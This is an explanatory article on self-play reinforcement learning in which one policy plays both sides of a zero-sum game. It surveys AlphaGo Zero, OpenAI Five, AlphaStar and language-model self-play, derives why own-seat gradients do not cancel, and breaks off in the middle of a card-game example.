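# Self-play in which one policy plays both sides of a zero-sum game

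## What does it mean for one policy to play both sides?

Self-play trains a computer program to play a game by having it play against itself. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts and receives a number measuring how well things went, and a training procedure then makes actions followed by high numbers more frequent. Researchers have used self-play to build expert-level programs for backgammon, Go and poker, and more recently to improve the reasoning of language models. In many of these systems, a single neural network chooses the moves for both sides of a game in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

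### The vocabulary, in noughts and crosses

We can define the terms using noughts and crosses. Two players, X and O, take turns marking a three-by-three board. X moves first, and whoever gets three in a row first wins. Each side is a seat, with its own observations, actions and reward.

A policy is a rule that turns what a player observes into probabilities over its possible actions. Shown an empty three-by-three board, a policy might put 60% on the centre, 9% on each corner and 1% on each of the other four squares. A lookup table is enough for a game this small. In larger games, a neural network computes the probabilities using its weights (also called parameters), which are the numbers that training adjusts. A copy is one running instance of the policy, playing one side in one game. When a policy plays itself, two copies share one set of weights, so any change to the weights changes both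 players at once.

A reward is a single number that the learner receives after acting. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, define the agent's sole objective as maximising total reward over the long run. The total that a seat collects over one game is its return. In noughts and crosses, every reward is 0 until the last move, when the winner's seat gets +1 and the loser's gets −1, or both get 0 for a draw. The textbook definition covers one agent with one stream of reward, but a policy that plays itself receives two streams, one for each seat, and any gain in one is an equal loss in the other.

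A game is zero-sum if the returns of the opposing seats always add up to zero. It is symmetric if swapping the two players' strategies swaps their returns, so that neither seat has a built-in advantage. Rock-paper-scissors is both. Noughts and crosses is zero-sum but not symmetric, because X moves first. If both players pick squares at random, X wins about 58% of games and O about 29%. Choosing who starts by coin flip would make the game symmetric.

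The term "Nash equilibrium" comes from game theory. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against given opponents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two flawless players of noughts and crosses are in equilibrium because every game ends in a draw and neither can do better while the other stays flawless. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time.

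### One round of self-play

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses and two other small games. In noughts and crosses, the program starts with an empty board and assigns even-numbered turns to one player and odd-numbered turns to the other. On every turn, the same model receives the position as text, with a prompt that specifies which player it is acting for, and writes out some reasoning followed by a move. The game's code plays the move and passes the turn. When the game ends, the code calculates one player's score and gives the other player the negative of that score.

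Suppose X opens in the centre and O replies at the top middle, which is a mistake. X takes the top left corner and threatens the diagonal. O blocks at the bottom right. X takes the bottom left corner, which threatens both the left column and the other diagonal, and O can block only one. X wins on the seventh move. The record now holds X's four moves with a return of +1 and O's three moves with a return of −1.

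Both halves of the record go to the learner, the part of the program that changes the weights. It adjusts the weights to make X's four moves more likely in the positions where they were played, and adjusts the same weights to make O's three moves less likely. This discourages even O's correct block at the bottom right, because the update uses only the final result. Over many games such errors tend to average out, since good moves appear in won games more often than bad ones do. Liu and colleagues also subtract from each return a running average for that game and seat, so that X gets no credit just for moving first. Their training runs used 400 such updates, each on 128 samples of play.

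Both copies play the next game with the updated weights, so X is slightly more likely to repeat the winning line and O is slightly less likely to allow it.

### What the word "self-play" covers

This is only one of the things that people mean by self-play. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, in *A Generalized Framework for Self-Play Training*, complain that the term never had a formal definition and that researchers have used it in conflicting ways. Many assume that it applies only when every player in the game follows the latest version of the policy. In practice it covers at least three arrangements:

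- Current weights in both seats. Whenever the weights change, both players change. Hernandez and colleagues call this naive self-play, and it is what happens in the round just described.
- Current weights in one seat and a frozen earlier version in the other. From time to time the program stores the weights, and training never touches the stored set again. Zhang and colleagues list several ways to pick the opponent: always the version just before the current one, a uniform draw from all earlier versions, a uniform draw from the more recent ones, or a weighted draw that can favour the versions the learner finds hardest to beat.
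- A league, meaning a population of separately trained policies and their frozen earlier versions that serve as one another's opponents. In one variant that Hernandez and colleagues describe, each learner meets opponents of similar skill, and the program drops weak members and replaces them with altered versions of the others.

The two opposed rewards from one game train the same set of weights only when the current weights play both sides. When the learner plays a frozen version of itself, it trains on its own side of the record and the opponent's return is not used. The learner may play X in one game and O in the next, so its weights still have to handle both sides, but they never train on both the win and the loss from the same game. Its average return can also rise above zero, because the matching losses go to weights that are no longer learning. In a league, the opposed rewards go to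 different networks, each trained to improve its own results.

One practical reason to prefer a frozen opponent, as Hernandez and colleagues point out, is that an unchanging opponent can be treated as part of the environment. Most guarantees that a reinforcement learning method will converge to a good policy assume an environment that does not change. Drawing opponents uniformly from a growing store of old versions has the drawback that the earliest versions, which often play close to randomly, are drawn most often over the course of training because they have been in the store longest.

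### From Samuel's checkers to language models

In 1959 Arthur Samuel published an account of a checkers program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, the most important being which side had more pieces. The program could play both sides of a game, which he found especially useful early in learning. But his attempts to have it adjust its scoring formula while playing both sides were "relatively unsuccessful".

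So Samuel split the program into two players. Alpha adjusted its formula after every move, while Beta kept one formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark. After three black marks (the usual setting), the program set the leading coefficient in Alpha's formula to zero, because the formula was presumably on the wrong track. Hernandez and colleagues credit Samuel with naive self-play, in which both players update a shared evaluation at the same time. His own account better fits play against a frozen opponent, and it suggests that he tried naive self-play first and gave it up.

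Playing both sides may not have been to blame. Sutton and Barto point to a different weakness in the learning method, which had no reward for winning. It adjusted each position's score to agree with the scores of later positions, so a formula that gave every position the same score would have needed no adjustment. The heavy, fixed weight on piece advantage made this outcome less likely but didn't rule it out, and the program did sometimes get worse during long runs of self-play.

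Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, tied learning to the result of the game. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that takes a backgammon position and estimates the chances that White or Black will win by a normal or a double margin. After each roll of the dice, the program scored every legal move with this network and played the one with the best expected outcome for the side to move. After each move, training adjusted the weights to bring the previous estimate closer to the new one, or to the actual result once the game ended. Both sides used the same weights throughout. Their opposing goals conflicted only mildly, because the weights had to learn only a single forecast of the game, which the program used to choose the moves that favoured whichever side was playing.

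TD-Gammon started training with random weights, so it played randomly at first. Early games ran for hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal human game, and Tesauro called it "rather surprising" that much learning happened at all. After 200,000 games, a network with no built-in knowledge of backgammon strategy played about as well as his earlier program, Neurogammon. Neurogammon had learned from recorded expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Version 2.1 of TD-Gammon, which also used hand-designed features of the position, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

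The introductory example in Sutton and Barto's textbook is a learner at noughts and crosses that keeps a table with an estimated chance of winning from every position. After most moves, it shifts the estimate for the earlier position a fraction of the way towards the estimate for the later one. Against any fixed opponent, if the fraction shrinks properly over time, the estimates converge to the true chances of winning under best play by the learner, and its moves become the best ones against that opponent. In Exercise 1.1, the first in the book, Sutton and Barto ask what would happen if the algorithm instead played against itself, with both sides learning, and whether it would learn a different policy.

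In *self play in reinforcement learning*, a poster on the forum Cross Validated noted that the exercise could mean two learners with a table each, or one learner with a single table for both sides. In either case, the convergence guarantee no longer applies, because it assumes an opponent that stays the same. The learned policy would probably differ too. Setting traps is worthwhile against a careless opponent, even at some risk, but an opponent that learns will stop falling into them. If learning goes well on both sides, play should drift towards the equilibrium, where every game is a draw.

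Later systems were far larger. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined human expert games with self-play, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*). AlphaGo Zero learned without the human games, and OpenAI Five and AlphaStar applied self-play to the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. With language models, the aim has shifted from playing games well to learning skills that carry over to other tasks. Liu and colleagues wanted to improve reasoning, and after training on their three games, a model with four billion weights went from an average of 34.0% to 44.5% on eight reasoning benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. *Stratagem* (2026) starts from the same design, with one policy acting for both players. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, had a language model write 26 further games and again used one policy for both players. Self-play on these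 games raised a model's average over 13 benchmarks from 62.5% to 64.9%, on top of a larger gain from imitating a stronger model's play.

### The puzzle

In most reinforcement learning, a rising average return shows that training is working. But when a policy plays both seats of a zero-sum game with its current weights, the average return across the two seats is always zero, however well or badly it plays, because the two returns from each game add up to zero. Li and colleagues give this as their reason for defining the training objective separately for each seat.

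*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that a model can learn nothing from self-play under one setup of GRPO, a common method for training language models. In this setup, the model writes a single answer covering both roles, and GRPO scores that answer once for each role and pools the scores. The two scores' effects on the weights then cancel exactly.

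In each game, the policy receives +1 for the winning side and −1 for the losing side, or 0 for both in a draw. Its total reward therefore stays at zero however many games it plays, yet the systems described above still got better at winning.

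## How do the best-known systems assign reward to each side?

AlphaGo Zero labels every position with the final result for the player whose turn it is. OpenAI Five gives many small rewards during the game and subtracts each team's rewards from the other's. AlphaStar trains twelve separate networks, and the two sides have different weights in most of its games.

### AlphaGo Zero: the result for the player to move

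In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, so White gets extra points, called komi, as compensation. AlphaGo Zero's matches used a komi of 7.5 points, and the half point rules out a draw.

DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo programs used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, used a single network for both. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a network that takes in a position and produces two outputs:

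- p, a probability for each of 362 moves (one for each of the 361 points on the board, plus passing)
- v, a number between −1 and 1 that forecasts the result for the player to move, with 1 meaning a certain win and −1 a certain loss

Before each move in training, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates 1,600 continuations from the current position. At every step of a simulation, the search picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average forecast for the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus for moves that the network gives a high probability but that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds that forecast to the average for every move along the path. After the last simulation, the program turns the number of visits to each move into a set of probabilities,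 π, and picks its move from those. These probabilities usually favour much stronger moves than p does.

The network's forecast is for the player whose turn it is, so the search has to change its sign when crediting it to the other player. Suppose the network gives v = 0.6 for the position after a possible move by Black. It is then White's turn, so the forecast favours White and counts as −0.6 towards Black's move. One step further down, the search looks for White's best reply. Silver and colleagues leave this change of sign out of their formulas, but the search needs it, because otherwise it would pick the moves for Black that helped White most.

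When the game ends, the program stores the position, the search probabilities π and the result z for each turn. The result is 1 if the player to move in that position won the game and −1 if that player lost. In a game that Black wins, every position with Black to move gets 1 and every position with White to move gets −1. Training draws random batches of 2,048 positions from all the positions in the latest 500,000 games, so a batch mixes both colours, and winners with losers.

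Training then changes the weights, written θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

- **(z − v)²** is the squared error of the forecast. Suppose v is 0.2 in a position where Black is to move and Black later won. The error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training pushes v up. If v is also 0.2 one turn later, with White to move, the error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training pushes v down.
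- **−π·log p** measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. For each move, it multiplies the search's probability by the logarithm of the network's, then adds these up and reverses the sign. If the search gives three moves 70%, 20% and 10% and the network gives them 50%, 30% and 20%, this term is about 0.89. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.80 if the network matched the search exactly.
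- **c‖θ‖²** is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant (0.0001). It discourages large weights, which helps to prevent the network from fitting accidents of the training data.

The formula is the same for Black and White. Their opposing goals are reflected in the sign of z and in the search, which picks moves for the player whose turn it is.

The result z appears only in the forecasting term, so the network learns to copy the search's choices for the losing player just as strongly as for the winner. In the noughts-and-crosses training described earlier, by contrast, the final result made all of the loser's moves less likely, including the good ones. In AlphaGo Zero, a move becomes less likely only when the search ranks another move higher. Results still affect play indirectly, because they train the forecasts that guide the search, and the search's choices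 train the move probabilities.

#### How the board looks from each side

The network receives the position as 17 grids, or planes, of ones and zeros, each the size of the board. Eight planes mark the current player's stones, now and at the seven previous time steps, and another eight do the same for the opponent's. The planes include past positions because Go forbids repeating a position, and the current stones alone don't show which moves would do so. The last plane is all ones if Black is to play and all zeros if White is.

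The planes swap roles on every turn, so a black stone appears among the current player's stones when Black is to move and among the opponent's when White is to move. If we reverse the colour of every stone in a position with Black to move and give White the move, the first 16 planes stay the same. What the network learns about a pattern of stones as Black therefore carries over to White.

This works because the rules of Go are the same for both colours, except for komi. Silver and colleagues included the colour plane because komi is not visible on the board. Suppose the player to move controls 184 points at the end of a game and the opponent controls 177. If that player is Black, the 7.5-point komi turns a 7-point lead into a half-point loss. If that player is White, the same 184 points win by 14.5. Without the colour plane, the network would receive identical inputs in both cases and would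 give them the same forecast.

#### Which weights play

Both players in a training game always use the same weights, but these aren't always the newest ones. After every 1,000 training steps, the program tests the new weights in 400 games against the best weights so far. It uses the new weights to generate training games only if they win more than 55% of the test games. A player of exactly equal strength would pass this test about 2% of the time. Until new weights pass, training continues on games in which the best weights so far played both sides.

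A game can also end early based on the network's own forecasts. To save computing time, the program resigned when the search's value for the position and for its best move both fell below a threshold, and the resigning player got −1. A mistaken forecast would produce a mistaken result, which would then become training data for both sides. To keep the share of wrongly resigned games below 5%, the program played 10% of games to the end without resigning and used them to check for such errors.

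The first full training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games.

### OpenAI Five: one team's gain is the other's loss

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five players. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. The AI system OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019. It chose an action for each hero 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times in a game of about 45 minutes.

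*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a network of about 159 million weights. Five copies of it controlled the five heroes on a team, each with its own memory of the game. The newest weights controlled both teams in 80% of training games and played against an older version in the other 20%.

The learning method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes an action more likely if the rewards that follow it are better than forecast and less likely if they are worse. PPO also limits how far each update can go. Unlike in AlphaGo Zero, the rewards act directly on the move probabilities, so the definition of each hero's reward matters a great deal.

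#### Rewards during the game

With only a win or a loss at the end, it's hard to work out which of 20,000 actions deserve credit. OpenAI therefore rewarded events that experienced players generally consider good and penalised bad ones. Some rewards went to every hero on a team and others only to the hero involved:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
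| Destroying barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |

The penalty for a kill only reduces the total reward, because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which are rewarded separately.

Destroying barracks seems to earn more reward than winning, but the system multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes played. After 30 minutes, barracks were worth about 1.3, while a win was still worth 5. Heroes grow much stronger over a game, so without this reduction, late events would have produced most of the reward and training would have neglected the opening.

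The system also gave less weight to rewards further in the future, using a time horizon that rose from 1 minute to 14 during training. A win 20 minutes away counts for about a thousandth of its value with a 3-minute horizon and about a quarter with a 14-minute horizon. So early in training, the copies learned almost entirely from gold, health, kills and buildings, except near the end of a game.

OpenAI also tried a smaller run that rewarded only the final result, with a horizon of one hour. The policy learned much more slowly, but it still eventually beat a hand-written program consistently. So the extra rewards mainly made learning faster, at least up to that fairly modest level.

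The in-game rewards weren't a perfect substitute for winning. While debugging, one team member found that setting 128 of the trained network's parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the original, though its total reward stayed about the same. Berner and colleagues think this improvement was never found in training because training optimized the in-game rewards.

#### Subtracting the other team's reward

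These rewards don't add up to zero by themselves. For example, both teams can collect gold from computer-controlled creatures at the same time, which raises both totals. Without a correction, two teams of copies could both increase their rewards by leaving each other alone.

OpenAI made the rewards zero-sum by subtracting the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. Suppose one hero gains 200 gold, for a reward of 1.2, and nobody else earns anything. The average for that hero's team is 0.24, so each of the five enemies receives −0.24, and together they lose the 1.2 that the hero gained. If both teams gather gold at the same rate, each team's total is zero.

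The subtraction applied to every reward, including some that had nothing to do with the contest. At one stage, OpenAI assigned heroes to particular parts of the map and penalized them 0.15 for every second they spent elsewhere. Each hero on the opposing team therefore gained 0.03 for every second that a hero strayed, whether or not the opposing team had caused it.

#### Team spirit

The five heroes on a team share weights, but they don't automatically share rewards. In the gold example, one hero receives 1.2 and the other four receive nothing. OpenAI controlled how far teammates shared their rewards with a number called team spirit, written τ. If a hero's own reward is ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives:

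r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

With team spirit at 0, each hero keeps its own reward. At 0.3, the hero who found the gold gets 0.912 and each teammate gets 0.072. At 1, all five get 0.24. The team's total is 1.2 in every case, so team spirit changes how teammates divide their reward but not the balance between the teams. Mixing teammates' rewards before or after subtracting the enemies' average gives the same result.

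OpenAI wanted the copies to act for the whole team, which corresponds to a team spirit of 1, where all five heroes share rewards equally. But full sharing makes it hard to learn from individual actions, because a hero that does nothing useful still receives a fifth of each teammate's reward. OpenAI therefore started OpenAI Five's team spirit at 0.3 and gradually raised it to 1. In small tests, 0 worked best at the start of training, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon did better. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to work best later on, but these tests covered only early training.

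Until team spirit reached 1, a training game could involve ten different rewards, one for each copy of the same network. Even teammates' rewards weren't quite the same, since each copy received a larger share of the reward for its own actions than its teammates did.

#### Games against older versions

OpenAI included older opponents to stop the policy from forgetting how to beat strategies that its latest version no longer used. The system gave each stored version i a quality score qᵢ and chose it as an opponent with probability proportional to exp(qᵢ), so that weak early versions would not come up too often. After every ten new versions of the weights, it stored the latest one with a score equal to the highest already in the store.

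When the current weights beat a stored version, the system lowered that version's score by 0.01/(N·pᵢ), where N is the number of stored versions and pᵢ is the probability of drawing that version. When the stored version won, its score didn't change. Dividing by pᵢ compensates for rarely drawn versions having fewer chances to lose. On average, a version's score therefore falls at a rate that depends on how often it loses when drawn, so easily beaten versions gradually drop out of use.

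Berner and colleagues don't say outright whether they also trained on the older version's side of these games. They probably didn't, because they found that training slowed significantly when the data came from weights about eight versions out of date. They designed the system to keep the gap between zero and one version, and most stored opponents would have been far older than that.

In the 80% of games where the newest weights played themselves, both teams' data came from current weights, which could change during a game. A training game took up to two hours, and the machines fetched new weights about once a minute, so the version that finished a long game could be around a hundred updates ahead of the one that started it.

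#### How a copy's input identifies its side

OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers at each step instead of the pixels on the screen. Many of them described the heroes, buildings and minor creatures on the map. They gave each unit's position and health, with two yes-or-no inputs for whether it was on the player's own team and whether it was neutral. The same hero was therefore marked as a teammate in the inputs to five copies of the policy and as an enemy in the inputs to the other five. AlphaGo Zero's separate input planes for the two players' stones work in much the same way.

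Teammates see the same parts of the map, and their inputs are almost identical, so each copy also receives a description of the hero it controls. Without this, the five copies would have little basis for choosing different actions. A few inputs, such as the distance to each unit, are relative to that hero.

The two sides of the map, Radiant and Dire, aren't perfectly equal. Before either team had picked its heroes, the network estimated Radiant's chance of winning at 53% or 54%, depending on which team picked first. Subtracting the enemies' rewards makes the two returns sum to zero, but it doesn't remove Radiant's advantage.

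### AlphaStar: a league of separate networks

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a 2019 *Nature* paper by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes DeepMind's AlphaStar project.

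AlphaStar's basic reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount for time. Choosing opponents is more complicated, because StarCraft strategies can form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A policy that only learns to beat its latest self may go around such a cycle without getting better. DeepMind therefore trained twelve networks at the same time in a league. All twelve began by imitating human players, using 971,000 recorded games. During training, DeepMind kept adding frozen copies of them to the league as opponents, and after 44 days it had created almost 900 players.

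#### Three roles

The league had three **main agents**, one for each race. These were the networks that DeepMind wanted to make strong, and they never went back to their starting weights. Their games were divided as follows:

- 35% were self-play, which here means games against the current main agents of all three races.
- 50% were against frozen players from the whole league, with harder opponents coming up more often.
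- 15% were against past main agents that the learner could no longer beat and against past main exploiters. If there were no such opponents to worry about, these games became self-play too.

Three **main exploiters**, again one for each race, looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. An exploiter learns little from losing every game, so one that won less than 20% of the time played half its games against earlier versions of the main agents. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after four billion steps, the program added a frozen copy to the league and reset the exploiter to its starting weights. The main agents could then play against the frozen copy and learn to beat it.

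The six **league exploiters**, two for each race, searched for strategies that no player in the league could counter. They played against frozen players from the whole league. The program stored a copy of an exploiter when it beat every player in more than 70% of games, or after two billion steps. Each time it stored a copy, it also had a 25% chance of resetting the exploiter.

The program favors harder opponents by drawing each one in proportion to (1 − x) raised to some power, where x is the probability that the learner beats that opponent. It never draws an opponent that the learner always beats. If the power is 2 and the learner beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the learner plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games.

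For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the program used x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of about equal strength. It would then choose the same three opponents 18%, 50% and 32% of the time.

A later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, kept the league but gave exploiters specific goals, which made them much better at finding weaknesses. It also trained agents to model their opponents during a game.

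#### How much of this is true self-play?

Only a small part of AlphaStar's training put the same current weights on both sides. Vinyals and colleagues count 35% of games as self-play, but these include matches between main agents of different races, which are different networks. If a main agent is equally likely to face any of the three main agents, it plays itself in about 12% of its games, or about 17% when the other 15% of games also become self-play. The exploiters never play against their own current weights.

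The paper doesn't give the probability of each draw, but two independent reimplementations are consistent with this estimate. In *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, from the open-source reinforcement learning library DI-engine, the self-play option picks from all current main agents, including the learner. If the chosen opponent is too strong, the program substitutes one of that opponent's earlier versions. *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes similar matchmaking in a smaller reimplementation based on DeepMind's paper and pseudocode.

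Vinyals and colleagues don't specify whether a main agent learns from both sides or only one when it plays itself. In all its other games, the opposing rewards belong to different sets of weights.

#### Rewards for playing like a human

DeepMind rewarded AlphaStar's main agents for winning, and often also for following a strategy taken from a human game. The extra reward was meant to keep a variety of strategies in play. A network is very unlikely to discover a complicated strategy by chance, since one may require thousands of precise actions before it brings any benefit.

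These extra rewards, called pseudo-rewards, depended on two comparisons with the human game. The first was the number of changes needed to turn the agent's ordered list of its first 20 buildings and units into the human's. The second was based on which kinds of units, buildings and upgrades appeared at any point. Each type of pseudo-reward was active 25% of the time. All the agents also received a penalty when their action probabilities moved away from those of the network that had imitated humans.

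AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards aren't zero-sum, because two players can both follow their assigned strategies in the same game and both collect the extra reward. OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's rewards, but Vinyals and colleagues don't describe doing this. So although the wins and losses in an AlphaStar game cancel out, the full rewards used to train the networks may not.

#### Learning from each side's moves

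AlphaStar also used an update called UPGO, which can reward good moves in lost games. Suppose a player makes a strong move that improves its forecast from 0.1 to 0.4, then blunders and loses. Judged by the final result of −1, the strong move looks like a mistake. UPGO follows the game forward from each move until it reaches an action that seems worse than average, then uses the forecast at that point instead of the actual outcome. The strong move therefore gets credit for reaching 0.4 despite the later blunder.

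The forecasts drew on both players' observations during training. In StarCraft, a player can't see most of what the opponent is doing, so situations that look the same to the player can lead to very different results. Including the opponent's hidden army in the forecast can help separate bad decisions from bad luck. In DeepMind's tests against a fixed set of opponents, the average win rate was 82% with this information and 22% without it. The part of the network that chose actions never received the opponent's observations, so neither player could use them to cheat.

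AlphaStar's input distinguishes the sides by labeling the owner, for up to 512 units and other objects, as the agent, the opponent or neutral. A similar map layer shows who owns what at each location. The input also includes both players' races, although an agent's own race never changes because each race has its own networks.

The table compares the three designs.

| System | Who shares weights? | Whose reward enters the update? | How does the input mark the side? |
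|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Both players, in every training game | Both players'. The result trains the forecasts directly and the move probabilities through the search | Separate planes for the current player's and the opponent's stones, plus a colour plane |
| OpenAI Five | All ten heroes in 80% of games; in the other 20%, each team has its own version | Both teams' when the newest weights play themselves; probably only the newest version's otherwise. Each hero's reward is reduced by the enemies' average | "On my team?" for every unit, plus a description of the hero that the copy controls |
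| AlphaStar | Both players only when a main agent plays itself, in roughly 12–17% of its games | The learning agent's own result, plus pseudo-rewards for main agents. The paper leaves open whether both sides count when an agent plays itself | An owner label for every unit: agent, opponent or neutral |

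## Why does the policy improve if its wins and losses add up to zero?

The policy improves because training uses each seat's return separately instead of their total. For each seat, the program estimates how the weights should change to raise that seat's return while the opponent's play stays the same. It then applies both changes to the shared weights. In a symmetric game the two changes are equal on average, so they add up instead of cancelling.

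### Two gradients

A gradient is the direction in which to change the weights so that some quantity rises as steeply as possible. With only one weight, the gradient is just the slope of a graph. When one policy plays both seats, a seat's expected return has two different gradients:

- The joint gradient gives the change in the seat's expected return when the weights change for both seats at once.
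- The own-seat gradient gives the change when the weights change for that seat only and the opponent keeps playing as before.

In a symmetric zero-sum game, the joint gradient is zero for any weights. To prove this, let U(a, b) be the expected return of a player with weights a against an opponent with weights b.

1. Because the game is symmetric, the opponent's expected return is U(b, a).
2. Because the game is zero-sum, U(a, b) + U(b, a) = 0.
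3. If both players have the same weights θ, this becomes 2U(θ, θ) = 0, so U(θ, θ) = 0.
4. Step 3 holds for every θ, and a quantity that never changes has a gradient of zero.

*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) gives a longer proof of the same result. It first shows that two copies of a policy have the same expected return in any symmetric game. Changing both copies to raise one copy's return is therefore the same as changing them to raise the sum of the two returns. In a zero-sum game that sum can't change, so the gradient is zero.

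The own-seat gradient can still be large. Write ∇₁U for the gradient when only the player's weights change, and ∇₂U for the gradient when only the opponent's weights change. Changing both gives the joint gradient, so:

∇₁U + ∇₂U = 0

The opponent's return is −U, so its own-seat gradient is −∇₂U, which equals ∇₁U by the equation above. Any small change in the weights that helps one copy against an unchanged opponent would therefore help the other copy by the same amount.

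The proof only holds if the game is symmetric. In noughts and crosses with X always moving first, X's return can have a nonzero joint gradient. Following it would train the weights to play well as X and badly as O, since both raise X's return. The joint gradient of O's return is the negative of this gradient, so the two still add up to zero. The own-seat gradients for X and O no longer have to be equal, because X and O face different positions. These gradients may sometimes change a shared weight in different directions, but they don't have to cancel.

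### An example with one weight

Suppose a policy has a single weight, x, and its playing strength is f(x) = −(x − 3)², which is highest at x = 3. A player with weight v gets a return of f(v) − f(w) against an opponent with weight w, and the opponent gets f(w) − f(v).

Both copies start at x = 1, where their strength is −4, so each gets a return of 0. The slope of f at x = 1 is 4, so the player's return rises at a rate of 4 if only the player's weight rises. The opponent's return likewise rises at a rate of 4 if only the opponent's weight rises. But if both weights rise together, the player gains at a rate of 4 from its own improvement and loses at a rate of 4 from the opponent's, so the joint slope is 0.

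Training then moves the weight by 0.1 times the own-seat slope, from 1 to 1.4. Strength rises from −4 to −2.56, so the new version beats the old one by 1.44. But in the next self-play game the opponent also has a weight of 1.4, so both copies get 0 again. The table shows further updates by the same rule.

| Updates | Weight x | Own-seat slope | Score against itself | Score against the previous version | Score against the original version |
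|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 0 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 2.56 | 0 | 0.92 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 2.05 | 0 | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| 10 | 2.79 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.03 | 3.95 |

The policy gets steadily closer to the best possible weight of 3, but its score against itself is 0 in every row. This score doesn't measure skill, because a beginner and an expert would both score 0 against themselves. The own-seat slope, not this score, drives the training, which stops only when the slope reaches zero.

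Progress has to be measured against an opponent that doesn't change along with the policy. Liu and colleagues tested their language model against its version from 16 updates earlier. The newer version won 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. Chance might explain some of these small margins, but they fit the pattern in the table, where each version only slightly outplays the one just before it.

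Progress was much clearer against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which stayed the same throughout. Training on three games raised the win rate from 17.5% to 54.3% at noughts and crosses, and from 21.5% to 53.9% at Kuhn poker, a very simple form of poker. A player choosing moves at random won 24.5% of the noughts-and-crosses games, more than the untrained model, so part of the gain may have come from learning to write legal moves rather than from better strategy.

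The example assumes that every policy has a fixed strength, which isn't true of games like rock-paper-scissors, where beating the previous version may not be progress.

### Which return multiplies each action?

A program can't usually calculate these gradients exactly, because it would have to consider every possible game. Policy-gradient methods estimate them from games that the policy has played. For one player, the formula is:

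∇E[R] = E[R · Σ ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here R is the return, E is the average over many games, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives action a after observing s. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely, and Σ adds up these directions over all the player's actions. A positive return moves the weights in the summed direction, and a negative return moves them the opposite way.

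The logarithm comes from the probability of a whole game, which is the product of the probabilities of all its moves and chance events, such as dice rolls. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The probabilities of chance events don't depend on the policy's weights, so their terms have a gradient of zero.

With one policy in both seats, the opponent's moves depend on the weights too. Including them gives the joint gradient of seat 1's return:

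E[R₁ · (Σ₁ ∇ log π + Σ₂ ∇ log π)]

Σ₁ covers the actions taken in seat 1 and Σ₂ those taken in seat 2. If we instead treat each seat's opponent like the dice, we get one own-seat gradient for each seat. Their sum is:

E[R₁ · Σ₁ ∇ log π + R₂ · Σ₂ ∇ log π]

The first formula multiplies every action in the game by the same return, while the second multiplies each action by the return of the seat that took it. In a zero-sum game, R₂ = −R₁, so the two formulas differ only in the sign in front of seat 2's actions, and that sign determines whether the policy learns.

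In the earlier game of noughts and crosses, where O replied at the top middle and lost, the second formula makes X's four moves more likely and O's three moves less likely. The first formula, which uses X's return, makes all seven more likely, including the mistake that lost O the game.

#### The formulas with numbers

A simple card game shows why the second formula doesn't cancel. Each player shows a high or low card. High beats low, for returns of +1 and −1, and equal cards are a draw. The policy has one weight, p, the probability of showing the high card, which is currently 0.6.

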